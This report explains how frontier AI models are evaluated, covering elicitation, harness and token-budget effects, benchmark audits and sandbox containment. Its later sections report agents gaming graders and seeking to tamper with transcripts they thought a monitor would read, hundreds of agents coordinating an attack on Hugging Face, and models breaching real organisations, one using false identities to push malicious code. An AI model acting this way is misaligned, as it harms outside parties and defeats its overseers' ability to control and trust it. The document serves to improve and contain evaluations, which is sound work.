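# The skills needed to evaluate frontier AI models, and whether they can be certified

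## What evaluating a frontier model involves, and what could be certified

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluating one means testing what it can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, or whether it takes actions that nobody assigned to it. AI companies run these tests themselves and also bring in outside evaluators, who may work for a government institute, a nonprofit or a commercial firm.

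Governments and companies increasingly rely on these outsiders. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document voluntarily committing them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. There is no settled way to tell who is qualified. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, says standards for qualifying and accrediting assessors are still in their early stages.

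### One evaluation from start to finish

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a compact example of a frontier model evaluation. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. The Institute tested how much of a cyberattack the model could carry out by itself once a person had directed it to attack and given it network access.

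**Threat model.** This kind of evaluation starts by stating who could cause harm, what steps they would take, and which steps a model might make easier. Here, the attacker already has access to a company's network and relies on the model for the rest. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that its staff cannot translate test results into an assessment of risk without detailed risk modelling, which often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. The evaluator therefore needs to know how real attacks happen. Modelling a biological threat requires a different expert. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives an example about novices who lack laboratory skills. If experts believe that this lack is what stops them from making a weapon, the evaluator should test whether the model can get a novice through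 a laboratory protocol. The result would be much stronger evidence about the risk than a high score on a biology quiz.

**Tasks.** The evaluator then has to choose or build tasks that match the threat model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises third-party evaluators to define the ability in question precisely, and then to justify the claim that the tasks measure it, a property specialists call construct validity. The AI Security Institute already had capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, and a real attack links dozens of steps across many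 machines. So the Institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Building it required security expertise to make the steps realistic and software engineering to make the simulation work.

**Elicitation.** Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a low score reflects the model's limits and not the tester's. The AI Security Institute lists several methods: rewriting the instructions, changing the model's settings, training it further, getting round its safeguards, and building a harness (the software that gives a model tools and memory during a test). The score also depends on how much computation the model is allowed. On the cyber range, the Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.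 Performance was still improving at that limit, and the staff expected it to keep improving beyond it, so the result probably understates what the model can do. Elicitation can also inflate a score if the evaluator tunes the model on the same tasks used to score it, so the Institute keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Elicitation requires practical experience with language models, which a security specialist or a statistician may not have.

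**Runs.** Mythos Preview made ten attempts at the range. Someone has to launch such runs, record the settings, and work out whether a failure came from the model or from a fault in the test. Time is often short, so the AI Security Institute designs and reviews its experiments, and drafts the report, before it connects the model. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release but received four. SecureBio narrowed its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A competent evaluator with poor access can therefore produce a thin result, so finished reports are an unreliable guide to skill.

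Grading the cyber range means counting completed steps. Written answers about biology are harder to grade. Domain experts write a rubric of what a correct answer must contain, a second language model applies it, and people check that model's marks against their own. SecureBio also needs human scores to put the tested model's scores in context. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares the model's results on four sets of difficult questions with those of PhD-level experts.

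**Analysis.** Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three completions prove that Mythos Preview can finish the range, but how often it would do so is uncertain, and measuring that uncertainty takes some statistics. If the ten attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the completion rate (by the Wilson method) runs from about 11% to 60%.

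**Judgement and report.** The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks autonomously once it has access. It did not claim more because the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alerts. The Institute was also cautious about the model's failure to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. To interpret such a result, an evaluator needs to know the domain, read the records of the runs and not accept a conclusion just because it is reassuring. The report then has to give readers enough information to check the reasoning. According to NPR, system cards, the documents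 that companies publish with new models, often give little detail on how the results were produced.

These steps draw on attack or laboratory expertise, machine learning, software engineering, statistics and the ability to build a careful argument from evidence. No single profession teaches all of these skills. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a SecureBio team that spans virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. The Frontier Model Forum says it is rare to combine deep technical knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity.

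Published guidance does not fill the gap either. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out how to build new tests, how to interpret results, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Someone who had mastered the guide would know more about running tests than about designing them or interpreting their results. A single certificate for "AI evaluators" would have to cover several occupations or apply to a team.

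### Testing a model and auditing a company

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" in the White House document covers two jobs that need different people. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for this field, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. An auditor gathers information about an object and evaluates how far it fulfils requirements that someone must specify beforehand. The cyber range was a test that produced a measurement and had no pass mark. An auditor might check whether Anthropic followed its own safety policy when it received the result.

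Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that model tests alone cannot support a conclusion about a company. A model the public never uses can still cause harm, for example if someone steals it or the company deploys it carelessly internally. Besides evaluating models, their auditors would therefore examine information security, computing hardware and how the company makes safety decisions, and would need access to governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues doubt that every auditing organisation will have enough expertise for all of this, and suggest subcontracting or consortia for those that don't.

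Research for the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), carried out with the Alan Turing Institute, found a similar division of labour. Governance auditors need more soft skills, such as leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Both need to know the risks, the regulations and the sector in which a system operates.

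Some work lies between the two, such as what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review. The assessor examines how the developer reasons from its evidence to its claim of safety, without running any tests. A typical fault in that reasoning is to treat a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that the danger is absent. Reviewers need experience with structured safety arguments and knowledge of the threat, but they could do the job without having built a harness.

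### Certification, accreditation, registration and licensing

People use "certification", "declaration" and "accreditation" loosely, but the differences affect what a customer or a regulator may conclude from them. ISO/IEC defines certification as a statement by an independent third party that a person, organisation, process, management system or product has met specified requirements. When a company makes such a statement about itself, it is a declaration. Accreditation is a third-party statement that a testing, inspection or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities.

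Registration applies to individuals. The UK government describes it as an assessment of a person's existing skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards, with a regulated industry authority granting the status. Teaching, dentistry and law work this way. A licence, in ordinary usage, is the legal permission a person or firm needs to practise. Certification can be voluntary, in which case people and firms can trade without it. Under legal designation, which California's SB 813 provides for, the state names the bodies it recognises.

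| What the statement is about | Usual form | What the statement covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Certification, registration or a licence | The individual's knowledge, skill or experience | The UK Cyber Security Council's professional standard for cybersecurity workers |
| An organisation | Accreditation | Competence, impartiality and consistency in specific activities | Accreditation of certification bodies by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service |
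| A management system | Certification after an audit | The policies and processes that a standard requires | ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security |

One form can build on another, which makes them easy to confuse. In 2025 UKAS was piloting accreditation for organisations that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these certifiers. UKAS assesses the certifier, and the certifier audits a company's policies and processes. Neither step requires anyone to show that they can get a model to perform at its best.

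The UK government considered three options for outside assurance firms: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes that firms use, and accrediting the firms. It thought certifying or registering individuals was the most promising option in the near term. It had doubts about certifying processes because good practice is still emerging, so a certificate might imply a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to change their methods later. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the June 2026 launch of an AI Assurance Consortium, which has a year to write a code of ethics and a skills framework in preparation for a professional certificate. The government has suggested starting with AI auditing because it is relatively mature. If so, the first certificate may do little for the people who elicit capabilities or build cyber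 ranges.

### Certifying the evaluator or certifying the model

Certifying that an evaluator is competent is much easier to support than certifying that a model is safe, which requires a claim about how the model will behave in the world. In 2024, the AI Security Institute, then about a year old and called the AI Safety Institute, judged the science "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function". By certification it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It made that judgment at an early stage of the field and did not address whether anyone could examine evaluators.

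Doubts about certifying models persist, partly for newer reasons. Researchers told NPR in 2026 that test results are often a poor guide to how a model behaves outside the test, and that models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators can still do competent work under these conditions. The Institute's staff could not tell from ten attempts whether Mythos Preview would defeat a well-defended network, and they were right to say so. Promising safety on the basis of those attempts would have shown less skill.

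Both kinds of certification share a difficulty. An examiner must know what a good answer looks like to mark an evaluator's work, but the best obtainable score on a new model is usually unknown. A written exam avoids this problem by asking about methods, but a candidate may be able to define elicitation and still be poor at it. A practical exam is closer to the job but goes out of date faster. No model could solve the expert-level cyber tasks until April 2025, yet most were solvable a year later, and an exercise built around the weaknesses of one generation of models may teach little about the next. A skill can therefore be certified only if there is a test that competent evaluators pass, that incompetent ones fail, and that stays valid long enough to be useful.

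## Capability elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do

A test score depends on both the model's ability and the tester's skill. If a model solves a task, it can do that task, unless it cheated, guessed or had memorised the answer. If it fails, the cause may be a limit of the model, a bad prompt, a missing tool or a run that stopped too early. A score is therefore normally a lower bound on what the model can do.

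Mistakes in elicitation mostly make a model look less capable than it is. If an evaluator gets the prompts or tools wrong, the model will fail at tasks it could have done, and in a test for dangerous abilities those failures make it look safe. Neither the evaluator nor the reader can detect this from the score alone.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator gets from a model and the best score that model could achieve. The best score is usually unknown at the time, so the gap becomes apparent only when someone else gets a higher one. In 2024 Meta reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two sets of tests in which models had to exploit errors in how a program handles memory. Google's Project Zero security team raised those rates to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the harness (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced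 elicitation*).

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives three reasons for measuring what a model could do with some further work. Someone might steal the model and train it further. If the developer releases it widely, many users will try different ways to get more out of it. And the developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, which is harder to get away with if the evaluator tries to improve the score.

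According to *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, weak elicitation is acceptable as long as the developer is doing the full evaluation well by the time the model crosses a danger threshold. This is sensible when a model falls far short of the threshold, but an evaluator needs some skill at elicitation to know that it does.

### What the evaluator controls

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) breaks down what elicitation can add, although the models it tested are now old. The team, at the nonprofit Palisade Research, used 85 high-school-level capture-the-flag challenges. The benchmark's original harness allowed ten actions per task and showed the model only its most recent steps. With that harness, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks in a single attempt.

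The team then let the model see everything it had done so far and installed the hacking tools it kept trying to use. They prompted it to reason before each action, added a planning step, and allowed 30 actions and five attempts. GPT-4o now solved 79 tasks. When a stronger model, o1-preview, did the planning, the total reached 81. The team also changed one part of this best set-up at a time:

| Change to the best set-up | Tasks solved (of 85) |
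|---|---|
| No change | 81 |
| GPT-4o does the planning instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No extra tools installed | 78 |
| Ten-second limit on each command instead of five minutes | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| 10 actions per task instead of 30 | 77 |
| Model no longer has to return its commands in a fixed format | 73 |
| A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, does the reasoning and acting | 71 |

Differences of two or three tasks could be chance. But changing the command format reduced the number of tasks solved by eight, almost as much as replacing the main model with a smaller one. An evaluator who chose the wrong format could easily conclude that the model was weaker than it is.

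Some of the 81 successes may come from memory. One of the team's agents occasionally submitted flags from other tasks, and the team thought the models' training data probably included part of the benchmark. However, memorisation does not easily explain GPT-4o's rise from 26 solved tasks to 79, because its training was the same both times.

Evaluators usually need the developer's cooperation for two other controls, fine-tuning (further training) and access to a version of the model that does not refuse. METR recommends at least enough fine-tuning for the model to follow instructions and use tools reliably. A refusal scores zero even if the model could have answered correctly. METR regards refusals as a fixable fault because a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove them, and anyone with a stolen copy of the model could remove them the same way.

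Testing with safeguards on is still useful, since it shows what an ordinary user can get from the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and how they got around them. Without that record, a reader may think a model can't do a task when it only refused to.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of succeeding at a task in one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

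1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of independent attempts, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who tries once has a 95% chance of seeing only a failure. Even after ten attempts, the evaluator has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and could wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task.

The right number of attempts depends on the threat model. An attacker looking for weaknesses in their own copy of a program can try as often as their budget allows, while one attacking a live network may set off an alarm on the first attempt. The user also has to recognise a success. A hacker knows when they have got in, but a novice with 20 laboratory protocols may have no idea which one works.

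The formula applies to one task at a time, and it gives badly wrong results when applied to an average success rate. GPT-4 solved 40 of Palisade's 85 tasks at the first attempt with the original harness. If it had a 47% chance on every task, it would have solved practically all of them within ten attempts. Turtayev and colleagues found that it solved 53. Some tasks were easy for the model and others were far beyond it, and extra attempts make little difference to either kind.

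### Token budgets

An evaluator also decides how long each attempt may last. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of this choice by varying how much work models could do while keeping the models and the basic harness the same. The team, based mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with token limits far above those evaluators usually set. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in half of those attempts it learned whether its answers were right.

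On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token limit from the usual 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points to the average score. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, when the limit rose from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Both gains varied widely, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, extra tokens made almost no difference.

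Higher token limits also made little difference on software engineering, where the starting limit was already high. Nearly doubling the limit on SWE-Bench Pro, from 16 million tokens to 30 million, added 0.3 points. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on software tasks when the limit rises from a lower start, from 1 million tokens to 10 million. So an evaluator cannot assume that a domain is insensitive to the token limit just because one comparison showed no effect.

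Raising the token limit has a large effect on hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that in tests run with the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, the average run cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. A single run is affordable, but a full evaluation costs much more because it needs many tasks and several runs of each.

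AISI also estimates the longest cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models in mid-2026, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A government that planned its defences around the 2-hour estimate would be badly underprepared for an attacker using the larger token budget. Newer models tend to gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a token limit that was generous a year ago may now hide much of what a model can do.

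If a model's score is still rising when the runs stop, as Mythos Preview's was on the cyber range, that score is a lower bound, however well the evaluator did everything else. METR (2026) similarly argues that evaluators can report a raw score if more spending would not change it, but that otherwise the measure has to account for spending.

An evaluator can use the same number of tokens for one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on average, ten short runs produced a correct answer to 61% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, against 42% for one long run. On FrontierMath the average difference was small, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Splitting the tokens helps only if each run still has enough to make progress, which the evaluator has to find out by trying.

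Feedback also raises scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers added 25 points if it was told whether each one was right, and 9 points without that feedback. Such feedback is realistic for hacking or programming, where the user can run the code to see if it works, but less so for a question that only an expert could mark.

### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing, and the score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

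The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It lets the model write notes and choose which ones to carry forward. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets too long.

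The two headline figures are also not quite comparable, because they come from different reasoning settings. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at the maximum setting, and 54.8% and 99.9% at "high", two settings lower. The harness mattered more than the setting. Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort at "none". The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

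OpenAI had identified the problem in July, when it looked into a poor result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that staff read some of the failed attempts, in which the model dwelt on each move and made little progress. At first, the model just seemed unintelligent. Then staff noticed that the harness deleted its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. After OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score for its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra lend its account some support.

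ARC Prize uses the Standard harness because it wants to compare all models under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with its own developer's features. The Standard harness is a reasonable choice for ranking models, but the higher of the two scores is more relevant for judging danger, because someone trying to misuse a model would use whatever features made it work best.

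Either number can mislead a reader who does not know which harness produced it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

### What the skill consists of

Much of the skill is working out why a model failed. METR's 2024 guidelines call a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with ability and a simple fix would work on almost any task. For example, the harness may cut off the instructions, or the model may submit an answer without checking it, with plenty of tokens left. The evaluator should fix such faults and run the task again, even in the final test.

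A "real" failure has no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical idea, or be unable to use information from earlier in a long task. The evaluator should try to overcome these limits on practice tasks, but must accept any that remain in the final test. There are also trade-offs, where a fix for one task causes trouble in another. For example, an agent that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens.

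Spurious failures can be difficult to tell from real ones. METR suggests that a failure is probably spurious if it keeps happening in the same direction and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

Experienced teams run into harness faults too. In March 2025 Palisade entered an agent in Cyber Apocalypse, a large hacking competition, where it solved only 5 of 62 challenges. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade had not designed its harness for that. A week earlier, Palisade's agent had solved 19 of 20 challenges in a contest where everything ran locally. The Cyber Apocalypse result alone would have made the model look bad at hacking.

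A model can also test poorly because the provider is running a compressed version or limiting how much text it can process at once. The International Network warns that this is hard to detect from overall scores. It recommends comparing a few early results with the developer's published ones and investigating any large discrepancy.

Evaluators find such problems by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports on an analysis of 6,390 transcripts, which found refusals and faults in how models used their tools. Nobody can read that many closely, so evaluators can have a language model search for known problems, but a person still has to check a sample of its findings.

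An evaluator also needs to know when to stop. METR's rule is to fix every spurious failure, then continue until every major type of failure has been addressed, or until the five biggest have been addressed and new ones keep appearing. AISI and Irregular suggest watching the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls as a larger budget lets more runs finish, then rises when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that will fail anyway. The lowest point is a good guide to what an attacker with limited money would spend, but it is less useful for a hostile state, which might pay far more for one success.

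Too much tuning can inflate the score if the evaluator tunes and scores on the same tasks. The International Network calls this reuse of tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests keeping two to five tasks for a first look, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The tuning share can be smaller if the set of tasks is very large.

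AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) describes a checklist for some parts of elicitation, which covers choosing a baseline, running a pilot study and reporting techniques that did not work. But AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and its staff are still working out norms for the more intuitive side of writing prompts and building harnesses. AISI also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

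METR proposes something close to a practical examination of elicitation skill. The evaluator declares that they know of no easy way to improve the model's score dramatically, and a second team then tries to do so. METR also mentions testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which does not show an ability until it receives a password.

### Whether competitions or automation could replace the skilled evaluator

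If several teams compete to get the best performance from AI, nobody has to know in advance which teams are skilled. Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research tried this in March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions. AI agents and human teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges, and the AI teams competed for $7,500 in prizes. The organisers knew the field well but still underestimated what was possible. They had set the difficulty so that one of Palisade's own agents would solve about half the challenges, but it solved 14, and four of the seven agents entered solved 19.

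More effort did not obviously produce better results. One team, CAI, had spent about 500 hours of developer time on its harness. An individual competitor had spent 17 hours, and Palisade's other entry was an off-the-shelf coding agent with a prompt about hacking challenges. All three solved 19 of the 20 challenges, a score too close to the maximum to tell how much CAI's extra work had helped. The result is still the best evidence that individual skill matters less than evaluators might think.

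Cyber Apocalypse was harder, and results varied more. CAI solved 20 of the 62 challenges, while Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. Palisade's harness fault explains at least part of the difference, but building a harness that suits the tasks is part of elicitation. CAI's developers reported that it won first prize at a later contest, with 41 of 45 flags. Veas Chavez, del Mundo de Torres and Turiel (2025) conclude in *Cybersecurity AI* that "well-engineered" agents have effectively solved this type of competition. They are describing their own product, and none of these contests kept the underlying model fixed, so better models may account for some of the gap.

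The results of a competition also depend on who enters. Palisade invited nine offensive-security start-ups, three researchers and two frontier AI companies to the first contest, but only one researcher and one company accepted. CAI volunteered without a targeted invitation and was the only outside AI team at Cyber Apocalypse. Without CAI, the best AI score there would have been 5 of 62, and the organisers would have had a much lower estimate of what AI could do.

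Not every evaluation can become a competition. Entrants need access to the model, which a developer may not want to give before release, and the organisers must be willing to show them the tasks. Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon could be dangerous.

Automation can help more widely. The International Network says evaluators can have a language model refine their prompts. The gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured came from simple techniques applied the same way to every benchmark: larger budgets, summaries of earlier work and repeated submissions. A shared harness with these built in would save a beginner from many of the errors described here. But refining prompts automatically would not have restored the reasoning that the ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted after every move. OpenAI's staff found that fault by reading the failed games, which they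 did because they thought the score was too low for the model.

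## Building, containing and checking the tests

Even an evaluator who gets a model's best performance will report a wrong score if the test is faulty. A task may be impossible, or the program that marks it may reject correct answers and accept cheating. In 2026, models that were supposed to attack simulated targets broke into real organisations because the tests were badly set up. Preventing these failures takes a lot of software engineering and reading.

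### How an automated test works

A task environment consists of the instructions, files and machines that a model works with. SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems, is one example, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains its design. Each problem comes from a real fault that developers fixed in a public software project. The model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code. A grader then runs two sets of tests that the model cannot see, and the repair has to pass all of them. One set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct repair. The other checks that the repair has not broken anything else.

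The model works inside a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files, machines and networks it can reach. The evaluator's software records the transcript, and a separate log of network traffic helps verify it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team discovered unwanted activity in a cyber test by noticing unusual data leaving the system, before the staff running the test had reviewed the transcripts.

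Some graders check only the result. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the grader may just compare the submitted flag with the right one, in which case a model that cheated gets full marks. OpenAI had such a grader for ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could have received perfect scores by submitting them. They instead looked for other ways to cheat because they wrongly believed a second model would read their transcripts.

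A language model can do that job, but its verdicts depend on its instructions. METR used one to look for agents interested in tampering with their own transcripts and found clear evidence in at least 20% of them. Earlier searches had given estimates of around 50%, but their criteria were looser and also counted some other ways of tampering with the grader.

### Audits of well-known benchmarks

Three audits in 2026 found faults in benchmarks that the whole industry had been using. The audits' percentages are not directly comparable because the reviewers chose the problems differently.

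| Benchmark | What the reviewers examined | Problems with faults |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because a model often failed them | At least 82 (59.4% of those examined) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks, from which an automated filter picked 286 for closer review | 200 (27.4% of all tasks) according to AI agents supervised by a researcher, 249 (34.1%) according to software engineers |
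| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 147 (42%) |

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500. For the later audit, at least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem description. In one case, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

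The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved only the other problems would have scored about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Progress on the benchmark had slowed, and the audit suggests that much of the remaining gap to a perfect score was due to the tests.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes that described the later change to the code. OpenAI also got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. The benchmark therefore understated ability on some problems and overstated it on others.

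OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, so at least a tenth of all the tasks must have been both broken and passed. One likely reason is that some tests accept incomplete repairs. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a grader that accepted incomplete work would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

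Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. After human review, Epoch AI released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). It corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

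The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that collects Epoch's posts. The errors therefore mattered little for choosing between models, but they would matter much more for checking whether a model had crossed a fixed danger threshold, because that depends on the score itself.

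Subject expertise was evidently not enough to find these errors. OpenAI thinks benchmark faults are easier to detect than they were a short time ago, because models can now inspect tasks, tests and failed attempts in depth. But on SWE-bench Pro, the engineers found more broken tasks than the AI agents did, and were more than twice as likely to name weak tests as a task's main fault. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the first filter had passed, so both counts may be too low. Checking a benchmark now requires someone who can direct models to look for faults and knows what they tend to miss.

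### Keeping the model inside the test

Broken tasks can also make a test dangerous. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. METR found that these impossible tasks drove OpenAI's agents to search widely for ways to cheat. In July 2026, this search led them to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about how the grader worked.

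OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared an internal service for installing software that was not designed to keep its users apart. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Heavy use by agents had already caused an outage on 4 July, after which OpenAI investigated, fixed a vulnerability and switched to a fresh copy of the service. It approved a restart on 7 July without changing the arrangement that let the agents communicate, and by the next day they were exchanging messages again.

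Anthropic's failures were simpler. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but the connection was open and neither company knew. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company.

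Anthropic says that both companies could have checked the logs more thoroughly, and that testing every route to the internet beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner. It is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The online publication ComplexDiscovery points out that the OpenAI case was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular told Semafor that there had been no sandbox escape and no "current open issues". Irregular has experience building cyber tests, and AISI had worked with it on token budgets, so the ability to make a test realistic does not guarantee that the tester can contain it.

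AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given models internet access so they could download the tools they needed. It ran one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

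AISI attributes the incident partly to its own decisions. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with a correct prompt.

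AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It resumed them with a set of practices for evaluators who test models with reduced cyber safeguards, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out:

- Run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation.
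- Before the evaluation, have the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close human supervision and with no internet connection.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State in the prompt what the model may and may not do. Anthropic recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" over a claim that it has no access, which may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end any run that goes outside its scope.

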